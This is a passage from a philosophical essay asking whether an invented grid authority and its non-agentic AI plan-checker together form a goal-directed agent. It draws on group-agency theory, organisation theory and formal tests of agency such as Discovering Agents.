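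One possible restriction is to require feedback. Palermos, in *Loops, Constitution, and Cognitive Extension*, counts a person and a device as one cognitive system only if they interact continuously, each influencing the other. This excludes shopping lists and directory services, and also the outdoor thermometer, because the reader can't affect it. But it would probably also exclude the booklet of speed cards, which Hutchins treats as the cockpit's long-term memory, because nothing the crew does alters the cards.

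In the grid case, whether the system passes the feedback test depends on what the authority may change. If the board relaxes the threshold whenever too few plans pass, the verdicts and the settings affect each other. An authority that may not change the settings uses its checker more like a thermometer. Consequence-invariant training removes only part of this loop, because an operator can still move the threshold, which lies outside the predictor. It is unclear whether monthly changes are continuous enough for Palermos.

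A second restriction is that the system must have a stable organisation that marks itself off from its surroundings. *A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency* (2026) traces this condition to work by Barandiaran and co-authors in 2009. If an agent's boundary existed only because another agent drew it, that agent's boundary would need a further agent to draw it, and so on without end. A person and a thermometer don't maintain a boundary around the pair, but an authority maintains one around itself to some extent by deciding whom it employs, whose data it accepts and which equipment it is responsible for.

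Persistence is a related test. *Cognition spaces* (2026) measures how far a system is from losing its organisation, and defines agency as the sensitivity of that distance to the system's own choices, so lasting a long time isn't enough. A parliament might fund the invented authority for decades whatever the authority did, and its survival would then be little evidence of agency. The same work treats AI components that aren't viable agents themselves, including classical decision-support tools, as instruments of human agency, which is a description that fits a checker well.

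This test may exclude too much, though. The chess-move classifier and the person who always plays its top move are goal-directed as a pair, yet the pair needn't do anything to maintain itself. A system's pursuit of an outcome can be dangerous even if the system doesn't try to preserve itself. It seems better to treat feedback and stable organisation as reasons to take a combination seriously than as conditions it must meet.

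### Where to draw the boundary

Even with these restrictions, there is more than one reasonable place to draw the system's boundary. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, argue that this is true of agency in general. They borrow the physicist Niels Bohr's example of a person wielding a stick. Depending on the activity, the stick may be part of how the person acts and observes, and the boundary could plausibly go on either side of it.

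Abel and colleagues think a similar choice arises for goals. One could say that a rock has the goal of rolling down the hill, and its behaviour would fit. Dismissing such goals requires a further principle, such as counting a goal only if it helps to predict what the system does. They conclude that any measurement of agency is relative to a frame, which includes a boundary and a standard for what counts as pursuing a goal. Their argument is philosophical, and they leave a formal proof to later work.

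Once the boundary and the standard are fixed, there are facts about how the system behaves, so some answers are better than others. For the invented grid authority, three boundaries give three different results. The checker alone pursues nothing. The authority and the checker together select plans for their savings, but only from the plans they receive. If the boundary also includes the planners, the system invents plans as well, and it can reach savings that the authority alone would never have found. Someone who wants to know whether the checker will lie should use the first boundary, and someone worried about the grid should use the third.

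An analyst who considers only one system boundary can be badly misled. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) warns that any safety analysis is valid only within its own frame, and that a detailed analysis is especially easy to mistake for proof that the system is safe. Even a perfect study of the authority and its checker would miss a flaw that all the planners shared.

Within the second boundary, the one this question is about, any goal the combination has depends far more on the institution than on the checker. The authority's choices would hardly change if it bought an equally accurate checker from another supplier, but they might change within a month if the government altered the fee.

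## The view that the institution is an agent and the checker one of its parts

If the goal depends mostly on the institution, then perhaps the institution is a group agent with aims of its own. On this view, the invented grid authority was an agent before it bought a checker. The checker gave it something like a better eye, and can be useful to the authority without having a goal itself.

### French's decision structure

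The philosopher Peter French defended an early version of this view in *Collective and Corporate Responsibility* (1984). He argued that a corporation has an internal decision structure, made up of an organisation chart and a set of rules. The chart shows who holds which post and who answers to whom, and the rules determine when a decision by the people in those posts counts as the corporation's. For example, the invented authority has decided on a plan if its three board members vote for it at a properly called meeting, but not if they only agree over lunch that it looks good. French concluded that corporations form intentions and can bear moral responsibility for acting on them. Manuel Velasquez objected that only the people in a corporation perform its acts.

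A checker fits easily into such a decision structure. A rule that the board may run only plans the checker has passed would set a condition on the board's decisions, as a quorum rule does. But a decision structure isn't enough to give a body aims. A committee could follow every rule and still decide one way on Monday and the opposite way on Tuesday, for no reason anyone could find.

### Aims, beliefs and a robot that picks up bottles

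Christian List and Philip Pettit use a stricter definition in *Group Agency* (2011), where an agent is something that represents its surroundings, has aims for how they should be, and can act to achieve those aims. Moen (2023), in *Groups as fictional agents*, adopts the same definition but denies that any group really meets it. The definition doesn't require consciousness, and List (2015), in *What is it like to be a group agent?*, tentatively argues that group agents have none.

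Corporations also seem to fit the usual computer science definition of an agent as something that perceives its environment through sensors and acts on it through actuators. *An Existing, Ecologically-Successful Genus of Collectively Intelligent Artificial Creatures* (Kuipers, 2012) takes this definition from a standard AI textbook and applies it to corporations. Some of a corporation's knowledge is in databases and reports, but most is in the minds and skills of its staff. Kuipers doesn't claim that every company is a separate agent. A tiny firm may be indistinguishable from its founder, whereas Apple pushed out Steve Jobs in 1985, which it could hardly have done if the two had been the same agent.

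In *Five elements of group agency*, Pettit (2023) uses a simple robot to show what pursuing an aim involves. The robot's only aim is to keep the glasses, cups and bottles on a kitchen table upright. To do this, it must detect which objects have fallen over, register the size, shape and position of each, and adjust its movements to suit. A sunflower reliably turns to follow the sun, but Pettit doesn't count it as an agent because it copes with only one narrow kind of change.

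Two kinds of robustness matter for this test. A system is situationally robust if it keeps pursuing its aim when its circumstances change, as the robot does when it meets an unfamiliar bottle. It is internally robust if it keeps pursuing it when its own parts change. For groups, Pettit requires that the way they update their attitudes should survive changes of personnel. Strangers on a beach who form a human chain to save a drowning child act together, but they do not qualify as a group agent, because nothing about their organisation determines what they would have done if the child had been on a crumbling cliff.

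Pettit also makes an exception for systems that someone has rigged from outside. If a hidden engineer steers the robot by radio, it may perform perfectly, but the aim of getting the bottles upright is the engineer's. Similarly, Pettit allows that a group that does whatever one spokesperson dictates might be better described as one powerful individual whom others have agreed to help.

The checker does badly on these tests. It has representations, since it reasons from a world model, and its verdicts vary from plan to plan. But if the invented board began ignoring the checker's rejections, the checker would go on returning the same verdicts rather than look for another way to keep risky plans off the grid, so it is more like the sunflower than the robot. The exception for rigged systems matters too. Suppose the board lowers its standards whenever savings fall, so that over the years the verdicts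 come to favour cheap plans. Someone who saw only the verdicts might think the checker wanted savings, but the board would be steering it, and the aim would belong to the board or the authority.

The hypothetical authority could do better. It would be robust in both senses if it found a new way to keep savings high each time something went wrong, such as when a power line failed, a planning company went bankrupt or all three board members retired. But if the savings collapsed when one persuasive member left, the aim of keeping them high was probably that member's and not the authority's.

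Pettit accepts that an agent's aims may come from its designer, so the authority can still count as an agent even though the government shapes its aims by setting its fee. The fee gives the authority something to pursue, but the authority must find the means itself. A minister who telephoned every month to name the winning plan would be much closer to the engineer with the radio.

The checker would still be a part of the authority, not a member. Pettit thinks that human group agents, unlike ant colonies, exist only because their members knowingly go along with what the group requires of them, even if some do so unwillingly because they need the wages. A checker can't go along with anything in this sense, so it belongs with the databases and procedures in Kuipers's account.

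### Three members and an inconsistent board

A group agent's beliefs have to be reasonably consistent, or it can't act on them. Voting doesn't guarantee this consistency, even on a board of sensible people. Suppose the invented authority's rule is to release a plan for use if, and only if, the world model is adequate and the plan is under the threshold. The authority's three members, Ana, Ben and Cho, judge as follows.

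| | The world model is adequate | The plan is under the threshold | Release the plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ben | Yes | No | No |
| Cho | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each member is consistent, but the board as a whole accepts both conditions for release and rejects release. This is the discursive dilemma. *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (List and Pettit 2002) developed it from a puzzle about courts, in which three judges must decide whether a defendant broke a contract. Most think there was a valid contract, and most think the defendant's conduct would have breached it, but only one judge thinks both. The court therefore finds the defendant liable if it votes on each reason separately, but not if it votes directly on the result.

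List and Pettit see a more general conflict behind the court's choice. A group can follow its members' views on each issue and risk contradicting itself, or it can keep its own views consistent and sometimes overrule a majority. They proved that replacing majority voting with another rule doesn't remove the conflict. Their theorem applies to groups of at least two people who judge two separate propositions and also whether both are true. List (2009), in *The theory of judgment aggregation*, states it as the impossibility of meeting four conditions together:

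- Universal domain: the procedure works for every combination of members' judgments, as long as each member's judgments are complete and consistent.
- Collective rationality: the group's judgments are always complete and consistent too.
- Anonymity: every member counts equally.
- Systematicity: the group's judgment on a proposition depends only on members' judgments on that proposition, and the same rule applies to every proposition.

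The proof for the invented board is short. Anonymity and systematicity together imply that propositions accepted by the same number of members must get the same result. In the table, two members accept that the model is adequate, two accept that the plan is under the threshold, and two accept that the board should not release it. The board must therefore accept all three propositions or none. Accepting all three is the contradiction we started with. If it accepts none, completeness forces it to accept their opposites, so it also contradicts itself by releasing a plan that it considers over the threshold on the basis of a model that it considers inadequate.

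To guarantee consistent judgments, a board must give up one of the requirements. If it votes only on the two conditions and lets release follow from them, it gives up systematicity, because it treats the conclusion differently from the conditions. If it obeys its chair, it gives up anonymity. *A Possibility Theorem on Aggregation Over Multiple Interconnected Propositions* (List 2002) proved that the problem also disappears if the members' judgments happen to have a certain structure. Roughly, one must be able to line the members up so that, on every proposition, all the supporters stand on one side and all the opponents on the other. Ana, Ben and Cho can't be lined up like this, because each of them votes alone on a different proposition. All three would have to stand at an end of the line, and a line has only two ends. If Cho had rejected both conditions, the members would have differed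 only in how cautious they were, and the majority would have been consistent.

### When the checker answers one of the questions

Now suppose the board agrees to accept the checker's verdict on whether a plan is under the threshold, and the checker passes this plan. Ben accepts the verdict and has no other objection.

| | The world model is adequate | The plan is under the threshold | Release the plan |
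|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Yes | Yes (checker) | Yes |
| Ben | Yes | Yes (checker) | Yes |
| Cho | No | Yes (checker) | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The board's judgments no longer contradict each other. In the theorem's terms, the board has given up universal domain, since disagreement about the threshold never reaches a vote. Only one yes-or-no question is left open, and List points out that majority voting on a single question of that kind can't produce a contradiction. If the checker had failed the plan, all three members would have rejected release, which is also consistent.

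A checker with no goals can therefore make an institution's judgments more coherent, which by List and Pettit's standard makes the institution a better candidate for agency. This is odd, because designers value the checker for having no agency. The gain in coherence doesn't depend on the checker's accuracy. A checker that passed every plan would have the same effect, as would a coin toss whose result everyone had agreed to accept.

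The checker also doesn't determine what the board will decide. Ben may have thought the plan was over the threshold because the model seemed too optimistic about storms. He could then accept the certificate as a correct calculation and vote against the model instead. Two members would reject the model, and the same two would reject release. The board would be just as consistent as before, but the plan wouldn't run.

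The effect also disappears if members dispute more than one of the other conditions. List and Pettit describe three workers deciding whether to give up a pay rise to buy a safety device. They will do it only if the danger is serious, the device is effective and the loss of pay is bearable. Each worker rejects a different condition, so a majority accepts each condition, but all three vote against the sacrifice. If an outside expert established that the loss was bearable, the worker who had denied this would favour the sacrifice. The other two would still oppose it, although majorities would still accept that the danger was serious and the device effective. The invented board would be in the same position if it also had to judge whether the specification covered everything that mattered.

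Choosing between plans that pass is a separate problem, because the checker doesn't rank them. Suppose Ana prefers plan X to Y and Y to Z, Ben prefers Y to Z and Z to X, and Cho prefers Z to X and X to Y. Two of the three prefer X to Y, two prefer Y to Z, and two prefer Z to X. The board has no consistent ranking, and the plans' valid certificates don't give it one. This is Condorcet's paradox from the 18th century, which List treats as another case of the same phenomenon.

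Groups can also contradict themselves over time. List and Pettit imagine a party that votes for lower taxes in January and higher defence spending in June, and has to decide in September whether to cut spending on everything else. The checker evaluates each plan as it arrives and does not assess whether this month's policy fits with last month's.

To handle such conflicts, Pettit suggests that members first take a provisional vote, then check whether it is consistent with their earlier votes. If it isn't, they find the smallest set of votes that conflict and discuss which one to drop. Pettit adds that the group could give the checking to a separate committee. A program could also do this, by listing the conflicting votes and leaving the board to choose between them. It would be a second non-agentic checker, with a different job from the one that examines plans. But neither checker can determine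 which commitments the board ought to give up. Pettit thinks a group forms a mind of its own when it makes this choice, because the result may be a set of views that no majority voted for as a whole.

### Whether explanations need the group

In 2021 List argued for taking such minds literally. One premise is that good explanations of social behaviour require group agents. List puts this as a point about method in *Group agency and social ontology*, saying that good social science often has to ascribe intentional states such as beliefs and aims to groups as well as to individuals. The other premise is that we have reason to accept as real whatever our best explanations can't do without, which is much the same reason people have for believing in electrons. Together the premises imply that we have reason to believe group agents are real.

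Ascribing aims to groups would be useful. An electricity trader who doesn't know who is on the invented authority's board could still predict that the authority will look for cheap plans. Usefulness doesn't make ascribing aims to groups necessary, but the discursive dilemma is supposed to show that it is. The same votes by Ana, Ben and Cho can lead to release under one procedure and refusal under another, so nobody can work out what the board thinks from the members' judgments alone.

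Moen accepts this but denies that the group therefore controls its own judgments. Someone sets the agenda, and members can vote tactically. Suppose the board votes only on the two conditions, and release follows if both pass. Ben and Cho oppose release, yet their honest votes help produce it. Either could have stopped it alone by voting against the condition they believed was met. Moen would infer from their honesty that they cared more about getting the board to endorse that condition than about the result. The outcome then follows from what the individuals wanted, and the procedure is part of the setting in which they acted.

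This shows that an explanation in terms of individuals is often possible, but it seems less convincing as a reason to prefer one. If we infer people's preferences from their votes, we can always find preferences that fit, so the explanation could not have failed. To test it, we would need separate evidence about Ben, such as what Ben told colleagues before the meeting. Moen's account also has to mention the voting procedure, since tactical voting makes sense only as a response to a procedure.

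Moen's argument is stronger when a group rejects something that all its members believe. Suppose Ana, Ben and Cho all think the world model is adequate, but Ben and Cho want to block a plan that the checker has passed. They can no longer dispute the threshold, so they vote that the model is inadequate. The minutes now record a belief that nobody on the board holds. Someone who treated the authority as a single mind would wonder how it had missed such good evidence, when in fact two members were trying to block the plan. Because members can't misreport the judgment that the checker makes, they are more tempted to misreport the others.

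*Group Agency* claims not only that group agents exist but also that facts about them don't readily reduce to facts about their members. *How to Be a Redundant Realist* (2012) argues that the second claim doesn't follow from the dilemma. Even if a group believes things that few of its members believe, and its beliefs depend on their views about other propositions, someone who knows the members' views and the procedure might still be able to predict the group's beliefs. The tables above show that this is possible for Ana, Ben and Cho. One could accept this and still hold that the board is an agent, just as a wave is real although its motion follows from the motion of the water.

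The checker makes it easier to explain the board's views by those of its members. Once the checker has settled the threshold question, the board's conclusions match the majority view of its members on every point, which leaves no gap for a group mind to explain. The checker therefore makes the authority more coherent but weakens one of the main arguments for treating it as more than its members. The remaining argument is that the board's belief about the threshold comes from the checker's verdict rather than from any member's reasoning.

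The premise about what is real causes less trouble in practice, but even defenders of group agency disagree about how to read it. According to Moen, List thinks that if we can successfully describe a group as having beliefs and aims, that is a good sign that it is an agent, while Pettit follows Daniel Dennett in holding that anything we can successfully interpret as an agent is one. Moen replies that scholars of international relations often model countries as agents without supposing that a country has a mind. The dispute might not matter to a regulator. If the hypothetical authority keeps finding new routes to savings no matter who is on its board, changing the fee is a better remedy than changing the members, even if the authority's aim is only a convenient fiction.

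### Groups with human and AI members

Philosophers have recently begun to ask what happens when some members of a group agent are AI agents. Storrs-Fox's *How to Hold Mixed Human-AI Groups Responsible* starts with Britain's infected blood scandal, in which the National Health Service gave thousands of patients contaminated blood products despite a known risk. Many people each made a fairly small contribution, so the blame individuals deserve may add up to less than the harm warrants. Storrs-Fox thinks the health service and the British state are also partly to blame, as agents in their own right.

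Such blame requires some grasp of right and wrong, which is why people don't hold dogs morally responsible for dirty carpets. A group of humans can get this grasp from its members. Storrs-Fox assumes that current and near-future AI systems lack it, but argues that a mixed group can still have it if enough of the right people remain. The harder condition is that the group could have applied this grasp to the particular action it is blamed for. This requires humans to play a suitable part in bringing the action about, but the essay doesn't specify which roles they must fill.

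The invented authority probably meets this condition when it runs a plan, since its board chooses the plan. It is less clear whether it meets the condition when it rejects the 800 plans. If one of them would have kept a hospital's lights on, the authority could have rejected it without anyone there looking at it. But people chose the threshold, and they could have arranged for someone to review the rejections.

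Storrs-Fox also considers whether one could treat the human members as a group agent and hold that agent responsible. This often won't work, because the humans may be no more of a unit than a company's left-handed employees, who have no aims or procedures of their own as a group. The hypothetical authority is different because its board could meet, vote and run the grid without the checker, though less safely. The checker has no goals, so it wouldn't count as one of the AI agents Storrs-Fox has in mind. The AI planners might, but they are outside the authority. The authority would become a mixed group in the full sense only if it brought in AI agents to do the work of its managers or its board.

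The philosopher Kendy Hess proposed a different comparison in a July 2025 keynote at the Oxford Institute for Ethics in AI's workshop *Artificial Intelligence and Collective Agency*. "Humans in the Noose: Organizational Structure as AI Technology" treats an organisation's structure as a kind of AI. French's rules for turning people's decisions into corporate ones look a little like a program run by people instead of computers. If the comparison holds, an institution that installs a checker has automated one more step in a procedure that was already partly mechanical. The invented authority would be no more of an agent than it was when an engineer checked the plans by hand.

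## The view that there is no single agent, only people and a tool

A sceptic would say that the authority is not an agent, with or without the checker. It consists of three board members, some staff and a program, and only the people want anything. On this view, the combined system has no wants of its own. Some philosophers, organisation theorists and sociologists have reached roughly this conclusion, though their reasons differ and partly conflict.

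### Whose body moved

Manuel Velasquez, who objected to French's account of corporations, argued in 1983 that an act belongs to whoever originates it by moving a body under their direct control, and that a corporation has no such body. *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* (Fourie, 2026) summarises the argument as holding that a corporation shapes its members' intentions and carries them out, but its acts always originate in the members. When the invented grid authority runs a plan, for instance, board members raise their hands and someone in the control room presses a button.

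In *Debunking Corporate Moral Responsibility* (2003), Velasquez explained why people still talk about what companies intend. A person's beliefs and purposes literally reside in a conscious mind, but a group has intentions only in an "as if" sense, which can be descriptive or prescriptive. "The authority wants cheap power" describes the authority by analogy with a person. A statute that makes the authority liable for what it intended prescribes that courts treat it as if it had a mind, but neither the description nor the statute gives it one.

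This may be right about moral responsibility, which was Velasquez's subject, but it matters less for safety. Pettit's bottle-righting robot has no conscious mind either, yet it would still find a way around an obstacle. The authority could do the same even if all its intentions were "as if" intentions.

### What "the authority" stands for in a sentence

Ludwig, in *The Ontology of Collective Action*, starts from grammar. "We built a boat" can mean that for each of us there is a boat-building of which that person was the agent, or that there is one boat-building of which each of us, and nobody else, was an agent. The readings differ only in whether "each of us" or "there is an event" comes first. The agents are individuals in both, so the sentence can be true without a further agent called "we".

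Institutions look harder to handle because they outlive their members. The US Supreme Court ruled in 1896 that segregation was constitutional and reversed itself in 1954, when none of the earlier justices remained. Ludwig deals with this by attaching a date to membership, so that the agents of each ruling are all the justices serving at the time. The court appears in his formula as the body whose ruling the justices reversed, but never as an agent.

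On this analysis, "the authority ran a cheap plan in May" means that there was an event in May, the running of a cheap plan, whose agents were the authority's members at the time and no one else. The checker counts only as a tool the members used, like a carpenter's hammer, because Ludwig traces all agency back to things that someone does simply by willing them, such as moving a finger, and a checker wills nothing.

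The analysis has some odd results. Ludwig counts people as members of an institution only if they accept its rules in a way that includes intending the whole arrangement to work. In *From Plural to Institutional Agency*, a review of Ludwig's 2017 book, Bratman considers a judge who does the job only for the salary and so lacks this intention. On Ludwig's analysis, statements about what the state does are then not about the judge. The same would be true of a bored engineer who pressed the button that started the authority's plan. Bratman suggests counting such people as members if they are responding to incentives that others set up with the whole arrangement in mind.

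The grammar also doesn't establish the sceptical conclusion. Ludwig says the question is whether sentences about groups require group agents, which leaves open whether some groups happen to be agents. To rule this out, Ludwig's book argues that an agent needs a whole web of connected attitudes, whereas a committee's mind may contain only "a handful of thoughts". Bratman wonders why every agent should need a web as rich as a human being's. Explaining a person's action by the beliefs and desires that caused it doesn't show that the person never acted. Likewise, an account of how members' intentions fit together might explain what an institution's action consists in without showing that the institution never acts.

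In *Group Agents are Not Expressive, Pragmatic or Theoretical Fictions* (2014), Pettit rejects three versions of scepticism about group agency: that it is a metaphor, that it really belongs to one or more particular individuals, and that it is not indispensable to explaining society. His requirement of internal robustness provides a test. If the invented authority kept finding cheap plans after all its staff had been replaced, the aim was not just the old chair's. A mere metaphor would also have given nobody a reason to expect the savings to last.

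The third version survives this test, because the fee gives every newcomer the same motive. Moen denies that ascribing agency to groups helps us predict what they do, since their members act strategically. A harder test would be to stop anyone at the authority from benefiting from the fee and see whether its procedures and training still kept the savings up. If they did, a sceptic could still say that people were following procedures, but the two sides would then expect the same behaviour and disagree only about what to call it.

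### Departments that take turns

Organisation theorists have a different reason for doubt, which is that organisations often don't behave as though they had a goal. Richard Cyert and James March wrote in 1963, "People (i.e., individuals) have goals; collectivities of people do not" (quoted in Gibbons 2019, *March-ing Towards Organizational Economics*). They described the firm as a coalition whose members never settle their conflicts. Members stay in return for side payments, which may be money or authority but are often commitments about policy. Gibbons gives the example of a business school dean who wins a majority of the faculty by promising to favour strategy over finance, which determines what the school will do as well as who benefits.

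The coalition holds together partly because it pursues its goals one after another, so nobody has to reconcile them. *Extending the Cyert-March Duopoly Model* lists this "quasi-resolution of conflict" alongside three other mechanisms: avoiding uncertainty, learning, and searching for solutions only when a problem appears.

Suppose the invented authority has safety, revenue and legal departments. After a near-blackout in January, the safety department gets the threshold halved to 1 in 20,000. Fewer plans pass and savings fall, so in June the revenue department gets the old threshold back in return for a promise of more inspections. In October someone sues, and the legal department gets a rule requiring more paperwork with every plan. No one ever weighs safety, revenue and legal risk against each other, so the checker's settings result from a series of bargains rather than a view about how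 much risk is acceptable.

Cyert and March also expected departments to slant the information they pass on, and their colleagues to allow for the slant. The safety department would learn to discount the revenue department's forecasts. The model predicts that the threshold will move in response to the latest setback, whichever department suffered it. If the authority had a single settled aim of raising savings, the threshold should move mainly when savings were at stake. Several years of minutes might show which pattern was closer to what happened.

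### Solutions looking for problems

*A Garbage Can Model of Organizational Choice* (Cohen, March and Olsen, 1972) drops even the coalition model's assumption that each department has clear preferences. It describes "organized anarchies", in which preferences are vague and inconsistent, members don't understand how their own organisation works, and people move in and out of decisions. Problems, solutions, participants and occasions for making a choice arrive in four largely independent streams. Each occasion is like a garbage can into which people throw whatever problems and solutions they have.

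A solution may therefore be available before anyone has a problem for it to solve. Cohen and colleagues give the example of a computer, a product for which somebody is trying to find a use. The same could be true of a checker. The authority may have bought it to prevent blackouts, and the legal department may later have presented it as a solution to lawsuits and the revenue department as a solution to complaints about bills.

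Cohen and colleagues turned the idea into a computer simulation with ten decision makers, ten choices and 20 problems over 20 periods. In each period, every decision maker puts energy into the available choice closest to completion, and every problem attaches to a choice by the same rule. The organisation makes a choice once the energy put into it covers the needs of all the problems attached to it. They ran 324 versions, with different structures, workloads and orders of arrival. On average, the simulated organisations made nine of the ten choices but left 12.3 of the 20 problems unsolved.

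The organisations could make many decisions while solving few problems because many choices were made without solving any. Some were made by "oversight", before any problem was attached to the choice, and others by "flight", after the problems had moved elsewhere. Even under the lightest workload, when the organisations had three times the energy needed to solve every problem, 45 per cent of completed choices were of these two kinds. In hierarchical organisations, the figure was 86 per cent for important choices that came up early, against 54 per cent for unimportant ones.

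In the invented authority's annual review of the threshold, the safety department might bring up ageing cables, the revenue department the fee, and the legal department an unsettled claim. The review might drag on for months until a budget round opens and everyone takes their problems there. The few people left might then set the threshold at 1 in 10,000 in an afternoon. Nobody's goal would explain that figure, even though it would look like a considered judgement about risk.

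These figures come from a simulation whose assumptions are based largely on studies of universities, and Cohen and colleagues expected the model to describe only part of what most organisations do. The model is a poor fit for the authority's monthly choice of a plan, because the fee makes the preference clear, the checker estimates the risk, and the same three people vote each time. It is a better fit for the setting of thresholds and specifications. A checker might therefore make an institution's routine decisions look purposeful while its decisions about thresholds and specifications remained haphazard.

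But incoherence alone doesn't show that there is no agent. People also attend to their goals one at a time. Someone may save money in January and spend it all in July, and we still think of them as an agent. Problem-driven search even counts as goal-directed while it lasts, since the department that is short of savings will try one route after another until it finds some. Cyert and March's authority would then have different goals at different times, rather than no goals.

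This reply works less well against the garbage can model. A person who forgets why they came into the kitchen is still an agent, partly because they usually remember. If an institution made most of its choices by oversight and flight, a goal would explain little of what it did.

### Agency as something people grant

Sociologists and anthropologists have questioned whether agency is a property of systems at all. Timaite and Castelle (2025), in *Agents without Agency*, argue that it is a status people give one another when they interact, so it can vary with the observer and the legal setting. They think it makes no sense to call an AI model "increasingly agentic" as if agency were a quantity that could be measured in the model.

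Timaite and Castelle borrow a framework from the anthropologists Nick Enfield and Paul Kockelman, who divide agency into flexibility and accountability, each with three parts. They applied it to six definitions of AI agents from the 1990s. All six included control and composition, but none included evaluation or entitlement, and only one included anticipation and obligation. The invented authority and its checker compare as follows.

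| Part of agency | The authority | The checker |
|---|---|---|
| Control: determining whether the behaviour occurs | Runs a plan or holds it back | Returns a verdict when someone asks for one |
| Composition: designing behaviour to accomplish something | Picks a plan for its savings | None |
| Anticipation: foreseeing how others will react | Expects anger after a blackout | May forecast reactions, but doesn't choose its answers for their effects |
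| Evaluation: facing praise or blame, and giving reasons | Answers to ministers and courts | Engineers test it, but nobody blames it |
| Entitlement: a right to act | Has legal power over the grid | None of its own |
| Obligation: a duty to act | Must keep the lights on | None |

This sceptical view can also be used against the other sceptics. If agency depends on being answerable, and ministers and courts hold the authority answerable, then the authority has about as much agency as anything can have. Velasquez's prescriptive "as if" intentions arise from the same legal practice, but Velasquez would not call the result agency.

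The argument is most useful as a warning about blame. Timaite and Castelle think companies have an incentive to persuade the public that AI models are agents, because the blame for failures may then fall on the model. After a blackout, the hypothetical board might likewise defend itself by saying that the checker had approved the plan. Timaite and Castelle want regulators to decide explicitly what may count as an accountable agent, much as California has granted and revoked permission for self-driving cars.

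But accountability for an institution's choices can change without changing whether the institution is goal-directed. Suppose a new law abolished the authority as a legal person and made its three board members personally liable, but left the fee and the procedures alone. Accountability would change immediately, but that wouldn't establish whether the authority's choices still shifted to protect savings when gas prices rose. One could investigate that by watching the choices. The members might become more cautious, so accountability can affect what the authority does, but it doesn't settle what the authority is pursuing. Someone must still decide what counts as pursuing a goal, and formal tests face this difficulty too.

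### Two switches and one alarm

If the sceptics are right, no group goal will corrupt the checker's use, but people could still cause harm together that none of them intended. Ludwig discusses a case from the philosopher Sara Chant in which an alarm goes off if two switches are flipped at once. Two people each flip one, and neither knows about the alarm or the other person. Together they set it off, though neither meant to and they had no shared intention. Ludwig thinks humanity is poisoning the environment in much the same way.

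At the invented authority, the revenue department might update the storm data less often to save money. The legal department might stop recording minor faults, because records can become evidence in court. Suppose each change doubles the true risk of a blackout, the effects multiply, and the world model reflects neither change. A plan certified at 1 in 10,000 then carries a risk of 4 in 10,000. The certificate is still valid for the model, and neither department knows what the other has done.

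A regulator might find this easier to repair than a group goal, since the authority as a whole would not look for another way to get the same result. But if the revenue staff's bonuses depend on savings, they will have a reason to find another shortcut once someone restores the storm data. From outside, this could look just like an institution defending its aim.

It may also be hard to find anyone to blame. Ludwig points out that if individuals are the only agents, responsibility for what a group does must fall on them, though not necessarily in separate shares. But here each department knew about one small change and had an ordinary reason for making it.

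## What formal tests of goal-directedness say about the pair

A series of convenient choices may come from pursuing an aim or from fixed rules and luck, and it is often impossible to tell which from the record of the choices. AI safety researchers face the same difficulty with machines, and some have proposed formal tests based on how a system would behave if circumstances changed, or on how well a supposed goal predicts its behaviour.

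### A mouse on ice

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines agents as systems that would change their policy if their actions influenced the world differently. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit would choose another price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe would stay the same size if the pipe were wider.

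In one worked example, a mouse starts in the middle of three squares and can go left or right. The ground is icy, so the mouse goes the way it intended with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips the other way. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left with probability 0.1. If the mouse heads right, it gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7. If it heads left, the probability is 0.3, so a mouse that wants cheese heads right. If an experimenter changes the odds so that the cheese is on the right with probability 0.1, the two results swap, and the mouse should start heading left.

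The mouse will do so only if it knows about the change, so the experimenter has to keep the change in place for many rounds to let the mouse learn from it. Moving the cheese once, after the mouse has set off, would not test for goal-directedness.

The method can also separate the goals a system pursues for their own sake from those it pursues as a means to something else. If the mouse's position no longer affected whether it got the cheese, the mouse would stop adjusting to how slippery the ice was, which would show that it had cared about its position only as a means of getting the cheese.

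### The thermostat and its designers

A thermostat is a borderline case. If someone altered a heater so that it cooled the room, the existing thermostat would still turn it on whenever the room was cold, so by this test the thermostat is not an agent. But if its designers had known about the change, they would probably have built it differently, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat and the process that created it, taken together, as an agent. They treat most AI systems trained by reinforcement learning the same way. The trained system no longer adapts, but training in a different environment would have produced a different system.

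For the invented grid authority, the equivalent of altering the heater is changing the effect of the checker's verdicts. Suppose the board announced that it would now run only plans the checker had failed. A frozen checker would give the same verdicts as before, just as the chess-move classifier gives the same rankings when its user plays the last-ranked move, so on its own the checker is not an agent.

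If the boundary also includes the engineers who retune the checker, the answer depends on what makes them retune it. If they responded to the board's announcement by swapping the labels "pass" and "fail", they and the checker would form an agent whose goal is a safe grid. If they relaxed the storm assumptions whenever savings fell, the goal would be savings. They might instead only correct the checker's forecasts against measurements. A similar component, the "critic" in some learning systems, forecasts the reward each action will bring. Kenton and colleagues class it as an agent whose goal is accurate forecasts, because it would learn different forecasts if actions had different results.

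By this test, even purely scientific upkeep can therefore give the checker and its engineers a goal. Where forecasts influence events, one way to make accurate forecasts is to make the world easier to predict, so the rule of consequence-invariant training has to apply to the engineers too.

### An experiment on the threshold

The widest boundary covers the whole authority, including the board. Suppose the government runs two trials on this invented authority. In the first, it replaces the savings-based fee with a flat payment, and the board lowers the threshold from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 20,000. When the government restores the fee, the board raises the threshold again. In the second trial, a switch to electric heating doubles the damage a blackout would do. The board receives a full briefing but leaves the threshold unchanged.

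The first result shows that the board kept the looser threshold because of the fee. A looser threshold lets more plans pass, which gives the board a better chance of finding one with large savings. When savings no longer earned the board a fee, it gave up the looser threshold, even though cheap plans would have saved consumers as much as before. The savings were a means to the fee, as the mouse's position was a means to the cheese, so the trial shows that fee income is a goal.

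A board that cares about blackouts could still produce the result of the second trial. Suppose the looser threshold earns the authority an extra £1 million a month in fees, the chosen plan always carries exactly the permitted risk, and a blackout does £1 billion of damage. If the looser threshold adds a 1 in 20,000 risk of a blackout each month, it adds £50,000 a month in expected damage. Doubling the damage from a blackout raises this to £100,000, still far less than the extra fees. Even a board that weighed the public's losses as heavily as the authority's income would therefore keep the looser threshold in both cases. It would tighten the threshold if the extra fees were removed or if the damage from a blackout exceeded £20 billion.

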